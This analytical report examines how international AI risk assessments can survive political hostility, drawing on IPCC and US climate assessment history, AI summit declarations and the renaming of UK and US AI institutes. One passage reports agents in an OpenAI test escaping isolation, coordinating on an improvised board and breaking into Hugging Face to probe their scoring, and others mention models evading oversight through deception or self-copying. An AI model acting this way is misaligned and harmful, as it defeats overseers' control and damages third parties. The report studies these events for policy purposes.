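# Keeping international AI risk assessments going under political hostility: lessons from climate assessment

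## What these assessments are and what it means for one to last

A risk assessment is a periodic report in which experts weigh the published evidence on a risk and tell governments what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body of 195 governments that has assessed climate science since 1988. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in full in January 2025, and a UN panel of 40 experts on AI issued a preliminary report in July 2026. Both AI assessments took shape while some governments were turning against the language of "AI safety". Climate assessors have faced partisan hostility for about three decades, and their experience is the longest record of what keeps such a report going.

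### Assessment, testing and regulation

Testing institutes do a different job. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body created in 2023, runs experiments on individual AI models to find out what they can do, such as whether they can break into a computer network. People who write assessments read what institutes, companies and universities have published and judge how strong the evidence is, without running such experiments themselves.

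An assessment doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, whereas a regulator has legal power. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, sets pollution limits and can penalise a company that breaks them. A regulator may rely on an assessment when it writes a rule, but assessors usually decline even to recommend a policy. They describe their work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning that they give governments information relevant to a choice and leave the choice to them.

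Testing and assessment are separate jobs, but they sometimes share staff. UK AISI supplies part of the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so a government that cuts or redirects its testing institute could also weaken an assessment.

### How the four assessments are built

According to the terms of reference for the 2010 *Independent Review of the IPCC Assessment Process*, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in keeping with a General Assembly resolution of December 1988. Its members are governments. Under its procedures (IPCC 2013), they decide whether to prepare a report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Elected committees of scientists, called bureaux, then choose the authors, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations send in. Three working groups each produce a volume, one on the physical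 science, one on impacts and one on ways to limit climate change, and a shorter synthesis follows.

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a US National Climate Assessment (NCA) at least every four years. The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP), which coordinates 15 federal agencies, has released five. *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes how the programme works. Hundreds of scientists from government, universities and companies write the text, and federal agencies, outside experts, the public and a committee of the National Academies review it. The programme has no central budget, because Congress gives the money to the member agencies. Its coordinating office was small, with $8.1 million in funding in 2020 and a staff of 25 contractors and three officials on loan from agencies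 in 2022. The White House science office oversees the programme.

The International AI Safety Report has no basis in treaty or statute. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace their mandate to the leaders who met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, shares the secretariat with UK AISI. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The writers narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new panel.

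The UN General Assembly set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. They must disclose conflicts of interest and publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's future is not settled, since governments may consider whether to continue it in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

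| | IPCC | US National Climate Assessment | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments, in plenary | US Congress | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | Experts whom the bureaux select | Hundreds of federal, academic and private-sector experts | Over 30 writers under Bengio | 40 appointed experts |
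| Who approves it | Governments, line by line for the summary | The federal programme, after agency and outside review | The chair and writers; no government | The panel itself; no government |
| Who pays | Governments, mainly by voluntary contributions | Federal agencies, from their own budgets | UK AISI and Mila supply the secretariat | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| What stands behind it | Decisions of two UN bodies, 1988 | Global Change Research Act of 1990 | A summit mandate | Resolution 79/325 |

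### How governments approve an IPCC summary

Few politicians read a full IPCC volume, which can exceed 1,000 pages. Politicians or their staff instead read the roughly 30-page Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line with its authors present.

Delegates already know the text when they arrive. Experts review the first draft of the volume, then governments and experts review the second draft together with a draft of the summary. Governments then send written comments on the revised summary, and the working group's co-chairs and a drafting team, by convention two authors from each chapter, have roughly two weeks to respond. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter based on interviews and observation of the sessions, reports that governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the meeting. Co-chairs time its release carefully because governments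 harden their positions if they get it too early and open the session with complaints if they get it too late.

An in-person session lasts about five days. Staff project the summary on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion in yellow. Authors explain the finding, and delegates raise their country's flag to ask for changes. When delegates cannot agree, the chair sends the passage to a "contact group", a scheduled side meeting usually chaired jointly by one developed and one developing country, or to a "huddle", which may take place in a corridor. Authors attend these talks and judge whether the new wording still matches the underlying chapters. The passage then goes back to all the delegates. They may still be working on the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day, and most sessions finish with an all-night sitting. In 2021, when the pandemic moved the meeting online,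 the session on the physical science summary had about 300 delegates and lasted eleven days, according to IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible* (2021).

The IPCC decides by consensus. Under its governing principles (IPCC 2013), it must explain differing views when it cannot reach consensus and record them if a government asks. Once a working group has approved its summary, the full Panel may note disagreements but cannot change the text. Governments "accept" the long chapters as a balanced account without debating each line. After that, apart from minor editing, authors may change a chapter only to make it consistent with the summary.

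In a factsheet, the IPCC (2024) gives two reasons for this procedure. Endorsement by the governments that will use the report supports its authority, and the authors' presence keeps every change scientifically sound. The second reason is only partly convincing. Authors can reject a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot always keep a true one in. *The Politics of Approval* found that sentences still become vaguer or disappear.

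Governments seldom fight over the physics. Before the 2014 session on limiting emissions, China's government complained that the draft focused too much on the years from 2000 to 2010 and left out emissions per person. Comments in line with developed countries' positions asked for more on developing countries' growing share of emissions. Each emphasis had implications for who should cut emissions under the next climate agreement.

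Many member governments also take little or no part in these sessions. About 100 attend, and roughly 30 do most of the talking. During the approval of the three volumes of the latest assessment, the European Union and its member states, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of recorded interventions. Most countries send a single delegate, who cannot attend two side meetings at once or stay through several nights of talks. The March 2023 session ended 49 hours late, and IISD, a research institute whose reporters follow the talks, noted concerns about a "lack of inclusivity".

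The AI report has no such session. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who read a consolidated draft at the same stage as senior scientists, companies and civil-society groups. Bengio and colleagues state that the advisers gave "technical feedback only". The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to incorporate, so no government can delete a line. But governments don't approve the text either, and a disclaimer warns that it does not necessarily represent the views of those that supported it. This makes it easier for a minister to dismiss a finding than if their own delegation had approved it, though approval clearly does not make dismissal impossible.

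Governments are even less involved in the UN panel's work. Its co-chairs hear views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution does not provide for states to approve the report. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to give administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel. He warns that an assessment can lose its scientific credibility if governments are heavily involved, and that complete isolation can leave policymakers with findings that are of no use to them.

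An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and its three rounds of review alone usually take about 24 weeks in total, which an annual AI report could hardly fit in. INGSA (2023), a network for scientific advice to governments, cautioned in a case study that transferring the IPCC model to other issues can go wrong without close analysis of the IPCC's role in climate science and politics. That caution applies as much to lessons about how the IPCC has survived as to lessons about how it is organised.

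### Four tests of durability

An assessment's durability depends on four things: continuity, integrity of content, participation and use in decisions. An assessment can do well on one and badly on another, so a new edition is only weak evidence that it is durable.

Continuity means that the report keeps appearing on the schedule its mandate sets. The law allows four years between editions of the US assessment, but the first came out in 2000 and the second in 2009. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), a federal court ruled that the delay violated the statute and ordered the administration to comply. The delay does not show that anyone tampered with the second edition.

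Integrity of content means that the experts' conclusions reach readers without political alteration, before or after publication. The IPCC makes this fairly easy to check because it posts its drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that weakened the message of the summary of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report. EcoWatch relied on notes from the one reporting service allowed in the room, and "weakening" is partly its own judgement. Because authors check each change against the chapters, a summary is more likely to lose force and detail than accuracy. Rewriting a finished report is more serious. In Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026), former leaders of the US programme objected to a government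 plan to amend the 2023 National Climate Assessment, whose authors, they wrote, had never been told which science to consider.

Participation means that the main governments and scientists keep nominating authors, attending, writing, reviewing and paying. In October 2018, after a week of negotiation in South Korea, governments adopted the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018), written for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, notes that the United States, one of the most important governments involved, refused to endorse the findings. The 2026 AI report also came out without US backing.

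Use is the hardest of the four to measure. Assessors don't make recommendations for decision-makers to follow, so a reasonable standard is that decision-makers work with the findings, even if they end up rejecting them. The IPCC's 2007 report met this standard. It contained a proposal for dividing emission cuts between developed and developing countries, which negotiators nicknamed the "Bali Box". They took it into that year's climate talks in Bali, where it shaped the discussion, though they eventually rejected it.

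The fourth NCA, which the first Trump administration released in 2017 and 2018, fared worse with the government that published it. The White House criticised the assessment, and a year after the second volume the administration gave formal notice that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement. States, cities and businesses may well have got more from it, since they also plan for floods and heat. The IPCC has had trouble getting its work used even when politics was less hostile. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a report on the design of a new panel on antimicrobial resistance, pointed to gaps in national and international uptake of the IPCC's work.

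### Why the question arose in 2025

In 2025, AI assessors could no longer be sure that the governments that had asked for their work still wanted it. The British and American testing institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and the US government dismissed the people writing the next National Climate Assessment, although the law still required the report. In the same year, Bengio's team published the first full International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly created its AI panel, with three-year terms and no dedicated budget. The people responsible for both had to decide how to fund the work, who would write the reports and how much control governments would have, just as political support was becoming less certain.

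## Recognising the attack: the Paris summit, the "doomer" charge and the arguments behind it

When a minister stops using the word "safety", an assessor has to work out why. The minister may doubt the evidence, dislike the rules that others want to base on it, or care more about something else, such as getting access to the technology at all. A government with other priorities may well keep supporting an assessment that is useful to it. An official who has decided that the people giving the warnings are "doomers", a hostile label for those who warn of catastrophic AI risk, is much harder to win over. Both attitudes have appeared at four international AI summits since 2023, and outsiders can easily confuse them.

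### From Bletchley to Delhi

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak spoke of seizing the opportunities of AI while giving people "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, struck the same balance. Its first sentence is about "enormous global opportunities", but its agenda for action is a better guide to what the signatories wanted, and that begins with identifying "AI safety risks of shared concern" and building shared scientific evidence about them. The signatories also recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the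 United States and China, signed the declaration.

Governments went into more detail at Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains three texts from the summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and named the International AI Safety Report as a source of common understanding that could guide their policies. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described how an AI model might pose a severe risk. It might give meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. China was not a party to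 any of the three texts.

France named the next meeting, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The first priority listed in its official statement is making AI more accessible to narrow digital divides. "Safe" is one adjective in a list that starts with "open" and "inclusive". The signatories credited Bletchley and Seoul with progress on safety, but they did not carry forward the Seoul ministers' work on weapons or loss of oversight.

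By the time governments met in Delhi in February 2026 for the AI Impact Summit, the word "safety" had disappeared from the declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, doesn't contain "risk" either. Its first heading is "Democratizing AI Resources". Under a later one, "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The embassy lists 89 endorsers, and Brookings, a US think tank, later gave a slightly higher number.

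| Summit | First aim in the agreed text | Treatment of severe risk | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Identify safety risks and build shared evidence | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusivity | Weapons; systems that evade oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Wider access to AI | Credit to earlier summits for work on safety | No | No | Yes |
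| Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI resources | None; "security" instead of "safety" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The summ hosts had their own reasons for the change, so it was not purely an American campaign. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Paris summit that he too favoured cutting red tape, though he said AI still needed regulation, according to the German broadcaster DW. India wanted to move on to practical results. A speaker at the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI*, a discussion of US-India cooperation, said the earlier summits had "laid really important groundwork" on safety and ethics, and that the organisers of India's summit had chosen the word "impact" to mark a shift "from commitments to outcomes". Many poorer countries have little AI to regulate and want more of it.

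An assessment can still lose political support without any government attacking it. The AI report depends on its summit mandate, which leaders at the Seoul summit strengthened by naming the report. The Delhi declaration takes note of a charter, two "commons", a network of science institutions and several sets of voluntary principles, but it does not mention the report, whose second edition had come out the same month.

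### Two refusals in Paris

About 60 governments and organisations signed the Paris statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, apparently for opposite reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine.

Downing Street said on the day that Britain had not signed because the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Baroness Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave a fuller explanation that July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. It did not sign the declaration, she said, because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with the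 harder questions that AI raises for national security. The government was therefore complaining that the text was too weak on one kind of serious risk. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, in line with this emphasis on security.

American officials declined to give reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* repeated reports that the Americans had objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". If those reports are right, the dispute in Paris was partly about vocabulary from American domestic politics and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

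Vice President JD Vance's speech, transcribed in *Remarks* (2025), is the best evidence of what the administration thought. He told the delegates, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and made four points: American AI would stay the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. His best-known line was that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, which would depend on power plants and chip factories. He also argued that the companies already ahead in the market often press hardest for regulation.

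Vance acknowledged some dangers. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and military intelligence, and he promised to protect American models and chips from theft. Near the end he added that safety concerns did not all go "out the window", though he wanted governments to focus on opportunity. He was rejecting a set of priorities, and the rules he expected to follow from them, more than any published scientific finding.

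A year later the United States signed in Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Michael Kratsios (2026), who led the US delegation and directs the White House science office, welcomed the move away from safety but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic". He complained that UN forums on AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" and repeated that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI. He also drew the comparison with climate himself, arguing that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucracy and centralised control.

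That sentence is a much clearer warning to assessors than anything Vance said in Paris. Once an official puts AI risk in the same category as climate, rewording a finding may not help, because the official objects to the kind of institution that issues it. But in the same speech Kratsios called public trust a bottleneck for AI and said that frameworks to safeguard the public are necessary to earn it. He wanted these frameworks to be national and specific to each use of AI.

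### Speculative risks

The "doomer" label covers several arguments that need different answers. One is that the dangers are guesswork. In Delhi, Kratsios objected to policy focused on "safety and speculative risks", which he contrasted with "concrete opportunities". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had made a more specific version of this argument in a post in August 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Sacks argued that the "doomer" predictions had already failed because they assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes a superintelligence. Instead, he said, several companies had models of roughly equal ability.

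Sacks had a fair point about the competition, and assessors should take it seriously, because a failed forecast is evidence against the reasoning behind it. But he addressed only one account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the dangers that the Seoul ministers described requires a single company to pull ahead. A terrorist group could get help with a weapon from the fifth-best model, and with more companies at the frontier, there are more places where a safeguard can fail.

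Some of these risks also materialised in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

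So the claim that AI agents can escape their controls and do damage is no longer speculative. Many claims about human extinction still are, because a break-in during a test is at most indirect evidence for them. An assessor who defends all of these claims with equal confidence is easy to criticise.

### Regulatory capture

The administration's favourite argument has been about the motives of companies that ask for safety regulation. Vance said in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for it, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. In October 2025, responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks accused the company, which makes the Claude models, of regulatory capture. This means bending rules to a company's own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy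 Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement a week later rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims", and that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company. Amodei's most useful argument concerned SB 53, a California bill that Anthropic had supported. The bill requires large AI developers, including Anthropic, to publish their safety plans, but exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million. That exemption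 is evidence against the charge that Anthropic was using regulation to crush start-ups.

This doesn't clear Anthropic of self-interest. A large company may still gain influence with regulators or a reputation for responsibility, and Vance's question is sensible to ask of any particular rule. The answer depends on who has to pay to comply, not on whether the company's warnings are true, because a firm can profit from an accurate warning. In August 2026, after leaving his post as AI adviser, Sacks repeated the charge on the podcast he co-hosts, according to Fortune (2026).

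Sacks made a broader accusation in late 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). He meant a network with a billion dollars from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. He named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz has paid for a good deal of AI safety research, but polls give little support to the idea that donors created the public's distrust. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before most Americans had heard the term "doomer", 45% of Republicans already told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

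Climate assessors faced a version of this charge when critics accused them of raising alarm to win grants, but big companies mostly opposed them. During the 1990s, oil, coal and car companies paid for the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that disputed the IPCC's findings, so nobody could plausibly argue that the IPCC was serving Exxon's interests. AI assessors don't have this protection. Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell the technology, and those companies also supply much of the evidence about the newest models. Because an assessment makes no rules, critics can only base a charge of capture on its authors, funding and sources, so an assessor needs to be able to account for all three in public.

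### The race with China

Kratsios described the administration's AI Action Plan as "a strategy for winning the AI race", and Vance warned in Paris that countries that buy from authoritarian suppliers are chaining themselves to a master. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vance suggested that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

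This argument is more serious than the others. Anyone who believes it must think advanced AI is powerful enough to decide which country dominates, which is hard to reconcile with the view that its dangers are speculative. It is a strong objection to a limit that only one country accepts.

It has much less force against a shared one. China signed the joint texts at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi, which shows at least some willingness to take part, though voluntary commitments are easy to sign. In September 2026, after a summit between the two presidents, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington would have little reason to set these up if it thought Chinese officials could not be persuaded to discuss the risks.

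The argument also barely applies to an assessment. Assessors don't slow anyone down by reading the literature, and a government in a race has good reason to want to know how easily a rival could steal its models or how often its own agents escape their controls. Climate politics has a close precedent. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, including China. The resolution badly damaged the Kyoto Protocol in the United States, and no president sent the treaty to the Senate for approval. The IPCC kept working and published its next full assessment in 2001. That is encouraging for AI assessors, as long as officials keep distinguishing between describing a risk and agreeing to a limit.

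### Present harms

Some critics of the safety agenda have politics nearly opposite to Vance's. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI regretted that the summit had achieved so little on governance, but still called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift" away from the emphasis on AI safety. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues objected to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that its signatories were worrying about hypothetical future systems while companies were already exploiting workers, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

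Attention is limited, so critics could be right that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one form of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result applies to members of the public who have just read a short text, and a minister with only an afternoon to spend on AI may behave differently.

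The summit declarations are a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms in what governments do. If it did, those harms should have become more prominent once the talk stopped, but they did not. The Bletchley signatories, who warned of catastrophe, also listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection as matters that governments must address. The Delhi declaration does not mention any of these six. It does cover the present concerns of energy use and retraining workers, but otherwise present harms disappeared along with the warnings of catastrophe. Four documents from different hosts cannot prove much about cause, but they give little support to critics who hoped that less talk of catastrophe would leave more room for civil rights.

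### Opinion by party

Climate assessors have seen a risk become a matter of party loyalty, although it did not start as one. George H. W. Bush, a Republican president, signed the 1990 act that requires the National Climate Assessment. The polling company Gallup has for years asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin, offering answers from "they have already begun to happen" to "they will never happen". In 1997, about half of each party's supporters chose "already begun". The evidence for warming had grown stronger by 2008, but only about four in ten Republicans chose that answer then, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, as the sociologist Riley Dunlap reported in *Climate-Change Views: Republican-Democratic Gaps Expand* (2008).

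Politicians seem to have led American public opinion on climate change. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tracked Americans' concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010. Party leaders' statements and votes had a large effect on it, as did the state of the economy. New scientific information had only a small effect, and extreme weather had no measurable effect. If opinion on AI follows the same path, the hostile speeches of 2025 matter more than their thin content suggests, and assessors cannot count on good evidence to keep the public united.

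So far AI has not followed this pattern. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited", or equally both. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life, but views on regulation differ* (Pew Research Center, 2025). The gap closed because concern rose more among Democrats.

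The pattern is similar on policy. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Eighty-eight per cent of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said yes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a measure, backed by Republican leaders, that was meant to stop states from regulating AI.

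There are reasons not to lean too heavily on these numbers. Pew's question was about a feeling, whereas Gallup's climate question was about a fact, so equal concern over AI may hide disagreement over what is wrong with it. One voter may be worried about censorship and another about job losses, and neither about a catastrophe. Early signs of a party divide have also appeared over whom to trust. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The gap may only reflect who was in the White House, but an official assessment depends on trust in government institutions. A wider divide may also need more time to develop. On climate, the parties took about a decade to go from half and half to three-quarters and four in ten, and at the end of 2025 ChatGPT had been out for only three years.

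### Washington's language during 2026

In February 2026 Kratsios could still treat the risks as speculative, but that became harder over the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, heads of leading AI companies began asking for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

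President Trump refused to slow AI development. Within two days of Amodei's essay, he had dismissed the idea of guardrails and, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026), offered himself as a substitute for them. Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

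On the same day he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to watch over them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The government made it with the industry's largest companies on terms they were willing to accept, which is closer to the situation Vance had warned about in Paris than a law with a revenue threshold would be. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

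Other Republicans were less relaxed. Senator Josh Hawley had already opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the AI companies too. These investigations suggest that the party had not made up its mind about AI risk in the way most Republican politicians had about climate by 2010.

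By October 2026, officials in Washington were talking about "super intelligence", a term Sacks had used a year earlier to mock the "doomers", and were asking companies to submit to audits. They still avoided the word "safety" when naming what they created, and they still opposed any slowdown. They may listen to assessors who can tell them how well an audit works or how often agents escape their controls. But they are likely to treat a report that reads like a case for slower development as they treated the warnings of 2025.

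## Checking what changed when the UK and US institutes dropped "safety" from their names

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. No law fixed either institute's name, so each government could change it by announcement.

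People who write AI risk assessments need to know whether the two institutes' work changed along with their names, because the institutes produce some of the best evidence on new models. The names alone are a poor guide, since a minister may rename an institute to protect it from hostile colleagues while its staff carry on as before. A minister may also cut an institute's staff without changing its name.

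### Five things to compare

An outsider can compare each institute's stated remit, budget, staff, access to unreleased models, published work and role abroad before and after the name change. The remit is the easiest to find, but it is only a statement of intent. Budget and staff show how much a government cares about the work, though a well-funded institute can still spend its money on something else. Access matters because testers who first see a model on the day of its release can't warn anyone beforehand. Published work matters most to assessors, since they can't cite unpublished tests. An institute's role abroad affects whether other countries can share in its results.

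Timing also matters, because since 2025 both institutes have been affected by many events that would probably have happened whatever their names were, including a change in White House policy on sharing models.

### What ministers told the institutes to do

Ten days after the Munich announcement, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not the public can download them. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes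 in his department.

Ministers insisted that little of this was new. In the UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described weapons, cyber-attacks and crime as priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is mostly right, but when the government founded the institute in November 2023, it also planned to test how AI models affect society. By ruling out bias, Kyle narrowed the remit, at least on paper.

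Near the end of the letter, in the passage that matters most to AI assessors, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that Britain could not afford to ignore such risks. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Kyle kept this danger, which critics of "doomers" dismiss as speculative, in the remit of an institute with "security" in its name. He justified doing so with an international assessment published less than a month earlier.

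Lutnick's tone was much more hostile. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The old institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, so he was presumably attacking the Biden administration's AI policy as a whole.

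The six duties that followed were more moderate. CAISI would write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. It would make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for national security risks. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones, and coordinate with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It would also represent the United States abroad.

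Two phrases in the list could change the work. CAISI's testers are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can demonstrate today whether a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, but they can't demonstrate in the same way what a much more capable model might do in three years' time, and the six duties don't mention loss of control. CAISI is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a foreign official who reads a CAISI evaluation may reasonably wonder whether the people who wrote it were defending the product rather than testing it.

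Even so, the American institute covered much the same hazards before it was renamed. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up an interagency group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's launch announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, listed the taskforce's subjects as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It also referred several times to public safety, which does not appear among CAISI's duties.

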